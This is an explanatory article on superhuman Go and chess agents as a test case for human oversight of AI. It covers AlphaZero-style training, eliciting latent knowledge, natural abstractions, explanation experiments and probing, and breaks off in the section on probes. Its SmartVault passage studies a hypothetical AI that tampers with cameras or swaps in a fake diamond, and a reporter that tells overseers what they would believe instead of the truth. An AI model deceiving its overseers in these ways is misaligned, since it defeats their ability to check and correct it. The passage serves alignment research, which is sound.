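# Superhuman game agents as a model for human oversight of AI

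## What the comparison claims, and how the game agents work

Superhuman game agents are computer programs that play board games better than any person can. The best known are AlphaGo, which the London company DeepMind built to play Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. These programs interest people who think about supervising advanced AI because they present, on a small and well-measured scale, a problem that more general systems also present. An overseer is a person, possibly helped by tools or other AI systems, who must judge whether an AI system's output is good and safe. An overseer can check the work of a weaker system, but checking gets harder when the system is stronger than the overseer. Go professionals have faced this difficulty since 2016, and chess players for longer.

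The most famous episode took place in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second of five games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. At move 37 AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, placing a stone diagonally against an opposing stone to press on it. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, explained that Go players learn from a young age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. Some players watching thought the human operator who placed AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Conn (2016) reported the same day that many commentators had suspected errors in several AlphaGo moves that later turned out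 to give it an advantage.

DeepMind's own staff also struggled to explain move 37. Marc Lanctot, who watched from the London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the coworker narrating the game, who knew both Go and the program well, paused, then tried to work out why AlphaGo had played there. The people in the room spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan. Silver credits move 37 with AlphaGo's win, though the professional An Younggil called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. So even with a full record of the game, it is not obvious how much move 37 contributed to the result.

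After the match, DeepMind stated in a post on its parent company Google's blog that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. The post gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. DeepMind could make such an estimate because AlphaGo began by imitating people. Google's *AlphaGo* describes how DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from expert games, until it could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time. The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how surprising a move is to someone who knows human play well. A terrible blunder would also get a very low probability, so a surprised overseer still has to find out whether the move is good.

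That is the simplest form of the overseer's problem, which is to judge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The spectators in Seoul could wait for the result, but someone deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation often has to decide before the outcome is known, and would like the system to provide the information it has. Getting a model to report its knowledge when nobody can check the answer is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). What a game agent can report depends on how it learns and chooses moves.

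### How an AlphaZero-type agent learns

AlphaGo had one neural network to suggest moves and another to predict the winner. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which has a single network with two outputs, or heads, that people still call the policy network and the value network. Given a position $s$, the policy head assigns a probability to each legal move, forming a vector $\mathbf{p}$. The value head gives one number, $v$, an estimate of how the game will end for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. AlphaZero learns by self-play, using only games against itself and no human games. Its parameters start at random values, so its first suggestions and estimates are useless.

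The network does not choose the move by itself. Before each move the program runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. AlphaZero's version is Monte Carlo tree search, and in training it consists of 800 simulations per move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the running average of every move along the path. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, spells out the rule that KataGo, a Go program of the same family, uses to pick which move $c$ to follow at each step. It takes the move with the highest value of

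$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value found so far beneath the move, $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy head gave it, $N(c)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of $N(c)$ over all available moves. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves with a high $P(c)$ that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit to the move.

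When the simulations are finished, the share of visits that each move received forms a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It tends to be better than the network's first guess $\mathbf{p}$, because it includes some looking ahead. The program picks its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, plays both sides in this way to the end, and scores the final position by the rules, which yields the actual result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

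$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes errors in the value head's prediction of the game's result. The second penalizes differences between the policy head's move probabilities and those produced by the search. The last term keeps the parameters small, and its $c$ is a constant unrelated to the moves above. The network thus learns to guess immediately what previously took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses. This loop repeats over millions of games.

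Without intervention, the search would rarely examine a move to which the policy head gives a very low probability. With KataGo's constant and 800 simulations, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 earns a bonus of about 0.003, while a move with a probability of one half still earns about 0.04 after 400 visits. Both programs therefore add random noise to the probabilities at the top of the tree during training. Wu noticed in informal tests that this was not always enough, because a good move can look bad on first evaluation and the search then drops it. KataGo therefore runs a minimum number of simulations on any such move it has begun to examine. The originality that impressed the spectators in Seoul depends on rather mundane measures like these. Silver describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another.

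According to Silver and colleagues, training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, which ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 of 100 games against the shogi champion program Elmo, with two draws, and 60 of 100 against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program for Go. AlphaZero's superhuman standing is inferred from these results, and the inference is safe because all the opponents were programs that already played better than people.

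Stockfish's evaluations in 2017 were easier to explain than AlphaZero's. Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that people had written and weighted, such as king safety, pawn structure and mobility, and it searched about 70 million positions per second. Nobody could follow the whole search, but each evaluation in it was a sum of named features. This approach never worked in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful heuristics for the game, and programs had to learn their knowledge from data or self-play. AlphaZero does without named features in chess as well. It outputs a preferred move, an estimate of the result and a tree of likely continuations. Its loss function rewards agreement with the outcome and with the search, and has no term for being understandable.

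### KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

Much of the research on understanding such agents uses two programs that anyone can download. One is KataGo, developed by David Wu. It reached superhuman strength in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation behind ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero's method. Later versions were trained for far longer, over 15,000 processor-days according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

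Part of the saving came from training the network to predict more. AlphaZero learns the value of Go positions only from who won each game. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Wu gives the example of a game that one side loses by misjudging a single region. The result alone doesn't show which region was responsible, but the final ownership of each point shows where the error occurred. When Wu removed the score and ownership targets, the network took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

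The score also affects how KataGo plays. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty, so some of its moves late in a won game looked slack to professionals. KataGo's search also gives value to points, though less than to winning, and this added value levels off for large gains. Wu designed it this way partly to make the program more useful to people analysing their own games. (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the extra outputs as training aids that play no part in choosing moves, but Wu's own account contradicts this for the score.) Go players already think in terms of ownership and score, so users can learn somewhat more from KataGo's outputs than from AlphaZero's, if only because Wu decided in advance which human categories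 to include.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the chess counterpart, an open-source project that started in 2018 and reproduces AlphaZero's method with computing power from volunteers. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, its developers switched in 2022 from convolutional networks, a design from image recognition, to transformers, the design behind large language models. Techniques for analyzing the inner workings of language models therefore apply fairly directly to Leela. The developers of Stockfish, which once ran on handwritten features, also train Stockfish 18's neural networks on over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data.

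### Two overlapping sets

Asking whether such a program "thinks like us" requires a unit of comparison. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It counts as knowledge if it helps to solve a task, and as a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. Their example is the concept of a beak, which helps people recognise birds. In chess, "king safety" is a concept because a player can apply it in thousands of positions that have little else in common. Based on this definition, they use transfer as a practical test. If one agent can pass the concept to another and the second then does better at the task, the concept was real and reasonably self-contained.

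Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Schut's co-authors, had earlier described human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. H contains what humans represent, and M contains what the machine represents. Concepts in the overlap, $M \cap H$, are shared concepts, which both people and the machine use. Concepts in $M - H$ are machine-only concepts, which the machine uses but people do not yet have. The remaining region, $H - M$, contains what only people know. Schut and colleagues criticize most interpretability research for trying to describe all of M with shared concepts. A person who studies AlphaZero's games using the vocabulary of human chess will find only concepts from that vocabulary, even if the network contains others.

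Self-play gives some reason to expect that game agents share some concepts with human players and also have others of their own. AlphaZero independently found the twelve most popular human chess openings and played each of them often during training. Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, in Dharna and colleagues, is more suggestive. Over 40 days, the program rediscovered corner patterns, called *joseki*, that humans had refined over centuries, then discarded some of them for previously unknown variations that professionals now study and play. But openings and joseki are sequences of moves, and two players can make the same moves for different reasons, so neither case shows what concepts the networks use.

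This picture is a simplification. People learn new concepts, so items can move from $M - H$ into the overlap. H also depends on whose knowledge we mean. Much of what a grandmaster knows is as foreign to a club player as anything in AlphaZero, and for oversight the relevant H is the overseer's. Machine-only concepts can also consist of familiar ideas connected in new ways. Schut and colleagues count such connections as superhuman knowledge, and much of what they extracted from AlphaZero and tried to teach to grandmasters is of this kind.

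What happened in Seoul doesn't quite fit either kind of concept. It belongs to a further category, unexplained play, which consists of moves shown to be good for which nobody has given a reason that people can apply elsewhere. The term leaves open what goes on inside the machine. A machine-only concept may lie behind such a move, or there may be no compact reason for it at all. In its match games, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second for a minute per move, or nearly five million positions per move. Sometimes the most one can say for a move is that the lines beginning with it came out better on average. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one source of superhuman ability, separate from new knowledge and from new ways of reasoning with old knowledge. Moves from any of these sources can look the same to an onlooker.

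Move 37 is hard to classify as either human or machine knowledge. Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge, while Schut and colleagues say people still discuss it as an example of machine-unique knowledge. Both could be right if players have learned to make the move without learning all the reasons it is good. An overseer who approves a decision because similar ones worked before is in much the same position.

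### The argument and its premises

With these terms the comparison between game agents and general AI systems comes out as a short argument:

1. Game agents outperform every human in their domain.
2. Their concepts match human concepts only in part.
3. General AI systems that outperform their overseers will resemble game agents in this partial match.
4. So what people have learned about understanding game agents, including where they failed, carries over to overseeing general systems.

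The claim that the agents are superhuman is the safest, as long as it refers to their results against ordinary opponents. It does not guarantee that every move is good. The claim that their concepts only partly match human ones is empirical, and researchers can investigate it directly by looking inside the networks and trying to teach people what they find.

Most of the doubt concerns the claim of resemblance. AlphaZero started from random play and never saw a human game, while general systems start from an enormous quantity of human writing, which ought to give them many more human concepts. But AlphaGo, which played move 37, also started from human data. It first learned to imitate 30 million moves from human games, then improved beyond imitation through reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever wins. Developers now train general systems in the same order. As Dharna and colleagues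 describe, these systems learn from internet text first and then acquire skills such as mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. Move 37 is only one example, so it does not settle how far a system drifts from its human starting point, but it does show that a system can learn from people first and still become hard for them to understand.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the conditions under which people study game agents do not matter too much. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth about a position is far easier to establish than the truth at the frontier of science or medicine. But a general system can at least try to explain itself in words, which AlphaZero cannot do, so it does not follow that failures of understanding in chess carry over to harder fields while successes do not.

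People also use game agents to make a different point, and the two are easy to confuse. A weak player facing AlphaZero cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Some argue by analogy that humanity would lose a conflict with a much more capable AI. Elo ratings are designed for this kind of prediction, which requires no understanding of the moves. They convert a difference in strength into an expected score. For example, KataGo's 239 wins in 400 games against ELF OpenGo correspond to a lead of 69 points.

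An overseer usually has to decide whether a system's recommendation is sound. A high rating is relevant evidence, and a chess player with nothing else to go on should follow the engine. But a rating averages over many games, and the recommendation at hand may be an exception. After the first game in Seoul, a spectator could have been quite sure that AlphaGo would win the second and still have been unable to judge its move on the fifth line. A rating also measures success at the system's own objective, which may differ from the user's. A Go player who wanted to win by as many points as possible would have got poor advice from AlphaGo in a won position, because AlphaGo was built to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

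## Theoretical arguments about concepts an overseer lacks

An overseer who cannot judge a system's recommendation could ask the system for the facts behind it. But developers train systems to answer questions by rewarding good answers, and they can reliably reward only answers they can check. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that predicts checkable facts also outputs it. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because anyone can wait and listen. Her thoughts probably aren't accessible, since a model may represent them in detail to predict what she says and still have no output that describes them. Christiano makes the same distinction between what a bank statement shows and how much money the account holder really has.

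Christiano expects the inaccessible facts to matter a great deal. A company that made decisions using only quantities it could easily test would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, and rivals would overtake it. He fears that people who can ask AI systems only about measurable proxies will lose out in the same way to systems that also use the inaccessible facts when they plan.

An overseer can tell who won a game AlphaZero played, because the rules determine the winner, but has no access to the features of a position that led the value head to its estimate, because the network doesn't output them. Mechanistic studies have found that a game network can even contain a winning line and still play a move that doesn't follow it.

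### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this difficulty with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and moving parts that guards a diamond. An AI system operates it because people cannot work out how to combine all the parts. The system relies on a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of the sequences that look good protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

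To predict the footage correctly when there is tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so it contains the information the overseer wants. Christiano and his co-authors, writing for the Alignment Research Center, consider adding a reporter, a second output head that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault, and hope that it keeps answering correctly in cases that people do not understand.

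At least two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and outputs "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The human simulator ignores most of the internal state. It infers what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage, and outputs that.

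A little notation shows why the training data cannot separate them. For a case $x$, let $m(x)$ be the predictor's internal state and $o(x)$ everything that a person gets to see. Let $c$ be the correct translation from internal states into a human picture of the situation, and $h$ the inference by which a person forms such a picture from what is visible. $A_q$ reads the answer to question $q$ off the picture. The two reporters are then

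$$R_{\text{translator}}(x)=A_q\big(c(m(x))\big), \qquad R_{\text{simulator}}(x)=A_q\big(h(o(x))\big)$$

People wrote the training labels, so every label equals $A_q(h(o(x)))$, which is the simulator's formula, and the simulator fits the data perfectly. The translator fits the data equally well unless people got any training case wrong, in which case it fits worse.

### The same problem in chess

Suppose developers attach a reporter to AlphaZero's network and train it to answer "Is White's attack sound?" Club players label 10,000 positions in which White has sacrificed a bishop to expose Black's king, and the developers try to keep only those that the players find easy. In a new position, White's pieces surround Black's king in the familiar way, and any club player would call the attack sound. But six turns later Black can stop the attack with a quiet queen move, and the value network rates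 White's prospects at −0.8, close to a certain loss.

| Position | True answer | Players' label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, attack works | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| Easy, attack fails | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound |
| In the training set, but players were wrong | Unsound | Sound | Unsound | Sound |
| New, with the hidden queen move | Unsound | None | Unsound | Sound |

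Training compares a reporter's outputs with the labels. On the easy positions both reporters get the same loss, so the data don't favour the honest one. Their answers differ only in the last row, where there are no labels to compare them with. If 200 mislabelled positions got into the training data, the loss would penalize the direct translator on all 200 and the human simulator on none.

Training may then produce whichever of the two is easier to find, and for this question chess probably favours the direct translator. The value head already holds most of the answer, so the translator needs little more than a cut-off. The simulator has to learn the habits of club players from the labels alone, since AlphaZero never saw a human game. A language model starts with detailed knowledge of what people believe, which makes imitation much easier. "Sound or unsound" is also an unusually convenient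 question because a single number can answer it. A single number would not explain *why* the attack fails, and the network might hold no compact record of the refutation if the tree search has to find it move by move.

In chess, the developers can also play the position out. If AlphaZero or Stockfish defends as Black, then some moves later Black is a bishop ahead with a safe king, which a club player can see. The developers can then label hard positions by their results and penalize the human simulator in the cases it gets wrong. This requires a strong program to play Black, because a club player would miss the queen move and lose, and the developers would again label the position "sound". In the SmartVault, carrying out the plan doesn't show the developers whether the diamond is safe, because once the camera is compromised, the footage shows a diamond whatever has happened to the real one.

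### Ontology mismatch

To examine whether better training data could fix this, Christiano and colleagues treat the question as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who tries to describe a conceivable case in which it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method.

The builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. This catches a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates the most thorough observer possible, which would still miss tampering that exploits physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but that might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues compare a future program that predicts how proteins fold with one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could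 easily take more computation to train, and they want a method that adds little to the computation needed for the original system.

The builder's remaining option is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if no human could have discovered it. The breaker replies that this model may have no variable for "diamond". This is ontology mismatch, where a machine and a person represent the same situation using different categories. A machine might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast politics using principles that don't refer to what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messier cases, where the machine's internal variables don't look like abstractions of any kind to a person.

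A chess network could have a mild form of this mismatch with human concepts. It could track some quantity that overlaps with king safety, mobility and pawn structure without matching any of them, and have nothing that corresponds to "attack". The mismatch is mild because the program's record of where the pieces are and who won will always match a person's. Christiano has made the related point that, outside games, an event people can't conceptualize is a danger to them only if it has consequences they can conceptualize. If so, truthful answers about those consequences may be enough for an overseer.

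Penalties on the reporter itself also don't guarantee that training produces a direct translator rather than a human simulator. A penalty on complexity should favour the translator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not, so the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor is big enough. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers penalties on computation time more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but it also describes possible cases where the simulator would still win.

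Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent. The analysis shows that none of the methods the authors considered guarantees a direct translator, but it doesn't estimate how often real networks would turn into human simulators. The authors found it plausible that training on easy questions would simply work.

### Olah's curve

How far a machine's categories drift from human ones may depend on how capable the machine is. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a hypothesis about this in his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah led the OpenAI team that studied the inner workings of neural networks. Hubinger discussed the post with Olah at length, but warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

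The hypothesis is a curve that plots how easily people can interpret a model against the model's strength. It starts high because anyone can read the coefficients of very simple models such as linear regression. It falls as models become more complex, because a middling network lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs and uses confused approximations instead. The curve then rises as stronger models form clearer concepts. Olah had found this pattern in image-recognition networks, where InceptionV1, for example, is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly alien, and the curve would turn down.

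Olah based the rising part on networks he had studied. The final decline is a guess, so a reader asked him where AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, would fall. Olah replied that without examining it he could offer only "wild speculation". He thought it must have abstractions that human Go players neither have nor anticipate, but added that this is true even of ordinary vision networks, from which he had learned a great deal about the features that distinguish dog breeds. He hoped that people could still understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. He pictured the decline as abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them but take more and more effort to absorb.

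So for Olah, how alien a concept is depends on how much effort people need to learn it. Games allow a rough test of this claim. If he is right, strong players should be able to learn some machine-only concepts, and the concepts of stronger programs should take longer to learn. If no expert could learn a program's concepts after years of study, that would suggest that some concepts are beyond people's ability to learn.

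A single curve may also be too simple. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* reproduces the curve and then considers different kinds of concept separately. According to the essay, there should be no decline for everyday objects, since there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people already use. Alien concepts are likely in physics and mathematics, where people also keep replacing their own concepts. Chess concepts belong to another group, concepts that people invent for a particular purpose. Nobody would invent "pawn" without already having the game, so there is less reason to expect every kind of mind to arrive at it.

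That argument applies poorly to the chess pieces, because the rules already define them for AlphaZero. It applies better to concepts such as the "bad bishop" (a bishop hemmed in by its own pawns), which players invented because it helped them. If the essay is right about concepts of this kind, studying game agents could lead us to overestimate how strange machine concepts will be in ordinary domains such as object recognition, but not in science.

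Hubinger doubted that the curve has to turn down. He thought the decline came from assuming an unaided human overseer, and that interpretability might keep rising or at least level off if the overseer worked with AI assistants. Two years later, Christiano and colleagues granted that such assistants would be honest and as helpful as their abilities allowed, but still found a gap, because explaining a piece of knowledge can take more work than acquiring it. This doesn't refute Hubinger, who claimed only that his outcome was plausible, but his hope depends on how much work explanation takes, which neither he nor they had measured.

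### The natural abstractions hypothesis

The final decline may not happen if the natural abstractions hypothesis is right. The hypothesis is that different learners in the same environment tend to converge on the same concepts, because some summaries of that environment are more useful than others. A machine that had never encountered people might then still form the concept of a tree or of temperature.

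Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each of them explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, one that they infer and do not observe. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable Bob uses, so long as it too accounts for the whole connection. Wentworth and Lorell show that she has this guarantee exactly when her variable $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

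$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

The first condition, mediation, means that given $\Lambda$, neither part of the world gives any further information about the other. The second, redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. The term $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $\Lambda$ after seeing $X_1$. The temperature of a gas in a container comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk give almost no information about those of another chunk some distance away.

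The proof uses the fact that Bob's variable must capture everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. Alice's variable can be recovered from either part, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Alice's variable must be recoverable from each part on its own because Bob could choose either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, and his variable has to determine hers in both cases.

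The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

If Alice is the overseer and Bob the machine, the theorem gives conditions under which a direct translator exists. The machine's variables determine the value of any of the overseer's concepts that meet these conditions. The theorem does not establish whether training would find the translator, which was the problem in the SmartVault. It also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. AlphaZero and a grandmaster both predict that a player who is a queen ahead will win, but their predictions differ in the positions where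 the grandmaster would want AlphaZero's help.

Still, the theorem suggests which chess concepts ought to be shared. If the two parts are a position and the same game ten moves later, a missing rook or a locked pawn chain will usually be visible in both, which is close to redundancy. A refutation that works only because a knight is briefly on a particular square will not be, so the theorem does not guarantee that it translates.

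The natural abstractions hypothesis predicts that game programs trained purely by self-play will contain human concepts, a prediction that probing studies can check. The hypothesis would gain stronger support if separately trained programs, preferably of different designs, shared concepts that people lack, and if experts could then learn them. Such concepts would seem to reflect chess itself rather than the quirks of one network. A superhuman program in which researchers could find almost no familiar concepts would count against the hypothesis.

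### The incompressibility argument

The opposing view is that some superhuman strategies cannot be compressed into steps a person can follow. Unpredictability alone does not show this. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves. So a weaker player can never fully predict a stronger one, but may still follow the reasons for a move after seeing it.

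*Strong uncontainability* describes a more severe condition, in which people would not expect a strategy to work even after being told exactly what it was. In its example, a 10th-century inventor given the blueprint for an air conditioner would have no reason to think that the machine cools a house, because the design relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. Chess and Go have no undiscovered laws, so this can't happen in these games. Game agents are evidence about whether people can follow long or intricate reasoning from known rules, but not about what happens when the rules are unknown.

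Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that even known rules may not be enough. To understand a move, on this account, is to break it into a chain of steps that are each simple enough for a human mind. Li takes the limit on a single step from physics. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, $k_BT\ln 2$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. An agent with a maximum power of $P_{\max}$ can therefore process only so much in a time $\Delta t$:

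$$B\approx\frac{P_{\max}}{k_BT\ln 2}\,\Delta t$$

If no chain of steps within this limit leads to the move, people can confirm that it works but never understand why. Li presents AlphaGo, particularly move 37, as the main real example.

The formula does not support that conclusion, because the heat limit it gives is far too high to explain why people cannot follow AlphaGo. It allows roughly $7\times10^{21}$ bits per second for a brain at body temperature running on 20 watts, the figure Li uses. In one second, that is about two trillion times the number of bits in a network with 100 million parameters of 32 bits each.

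Another difficulty is that Li uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. By that standard, perfect chess is very simple, because a short program could play it by searching every line to the end of the game, even though the search would take too long to be practical. If good moves resist explanation, the reason must be how much reasoning a person would have to do to follow the explanation, which Li's limit does not measure. Move 37 is also doubtful evidence, since Silver counts the idea behind it as part of today's Go knowledge.

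*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) reports that researchers have not readily compressed networks for classifying photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and that even small networks for recognizing handwritten characters do not reduce to anything people can read. It also argues that broadly capable systems should be less compressible than specialized ones such as Go programs. If so, game agents are easier to understand than general systems, and success with them is little evidence that the same methods will work on general systems. But the argument is about compressing a whole network. An overseer usually needs an explanation of a single decision, which could be short even if the network cannot be compressed.

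Claims of this sort have also been too strong before. *Chess Pure Strategies are Probably Chaotic*, from 1998, argued that small differences between positions grow so quickly that no static evaluator (a method of judging a position without looking ahead) could be very good. It concluded that human analysis could not be very good either. Static evaluators improved enormously once they became neural networks, an approach the paper had suggested trying. Chess had more structure than it appeared to, though people may not be able to use the structure that the networks captured.

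To be a convincing example of incompressible play, a move would have to hold up under deeper analysis, and every explanation of it would have to fail on similar positions. Longer explanations would have to be no better until they amounted to reproducing the search tree. Two experiments from 2026 come close enough to meeting these conditions to be informative.

### Putting engine moves into words

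*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests how far short, reusable ideas account for an engine's preferences. A language model writes motifs, which are small programs that return true or false depending on whether a board has some feature, such as a lead in material or a trapped bishop. The method keeps motifs that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, the method selects three motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one.

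They then scored the motifs on 100 positions from master games. For each position, they used the motif to classify 24 boards that had not been used to select it. Eight boards followed the better move, eight followed the worse one, and eight were near misses, in which the player began with the better move but later lost the advantage. The score was the lowest of the accuracies on these three groups. The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, averaged 29.6 percent in chess and 31.4 percent in Go. When asked directly for an explanation, without the search for motifs, it scored 3.1 percent in chess and 15.9 percent in Go. These direct explanations often named incidental details, such as White's queen being on d1.

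The 30 percent figure is not the share of engine play that people could understand. A program that guessed at random would average about 35 percent, since each of its three accuracies would be near one half and the lowest a little under. Real motifs can do worse than chance because a motif scores zero if it is also true of every near miss. When Press and Golubev picked the best motif in hindsight from all eight language models they tried, the average rose to 66 percent, but random guessing would reach about 60 percent with up to 24 motifs to choose from.

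Other results in the paper suggest that the motifs are somewhat informative. Simple evaluators built from sets of ten motifs agreed with Stockfish more often about which continuation was better when the motifs had higher scores. Fifteen titled players chose the motif-based explanation over the direct one in 60 percent of 232 comparisons, though the confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9 percent includes an even split. The study gives some support to a modest version of the incompressibility argument, which is that a single yes-or-no feature rarely captures why one move is slightly better than another. It did not test explanations with several steps.

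Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested descriptions of chess plans by having players act on them. They extracted Stockfish's plan for a chess puzzle, including its answers to the opponent's three best replies at each turn, and had a language model describe the plan in prose. A player then tried to solve the puzzle while able to consult the description. At each turn the test followed whichever of three opposing replies the player handled worst, so memorizing one line was not enough. The score was the estimated chance of winning from the final position.

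Thirty university students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with the machine's description and 0.531 with one written by a person. Perfect play would have scored 0.722, so the descriptions closed between a quarter and a third of the gap. The machine's description closed over half of the gap when the opponent always made the engine's first choice, so it conveyed the main line better than the exceptions. Two language models also took the test. Naming the relevant concepts, such as "fork", barely helped the stronger one, presumably because a concept does not specify the next move.

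These puzzles came from a book of chess tactics for children. People had long understood the ideas in them, yet most of the benefit of studying them did not carry over to games. So a player may be unable to use an explanation of an engine's move even when the move can be explained. Any test of incompressibility has to account for this ordinary loss, for instance by comparing how well players use explanations of superhuman moves and of familiar ones.

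Cui and colleagues also came closest to measuring compression itself. As they included more of the opponent's possible replies, the full tree of moves grew exponentially, and for some puzzles it became too large for the language model's input. The prose description grew much more slowly, and language models played about as well with it as with the tree. This suggests that a superhuman engine's plan can be compressed for short tactical puzzles. It remains open whether the same is true for slow positional moves like AlphaGo's shoulder hit, whose benefits may appear only a hundred moves later.

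## Probing studies: which human concepts the networks contain

If the natural abstractions hypothesis is right, even a chess network that has never seen a human game should contain human chess concepts. AlphaZero has no output for a concept such as king safety, so researchers look for it in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression, to predict the concept from those numbers.

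### How to train and score a probe

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's chess network in this way. They took 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. For each position, an ordinary program computed the value of every concept, and AlphaZero's network supplied the activations at each of its 20 layers. A layer has 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares. Call this list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$. For a concept with a numerical value, such as mobility, the probe is a weighted sum, $g(\mathbf{z})=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}+b$. To find the weights, McGrath and colleagues minimized

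$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(\mathbf{z}_n)-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1+\lambda|b|$$

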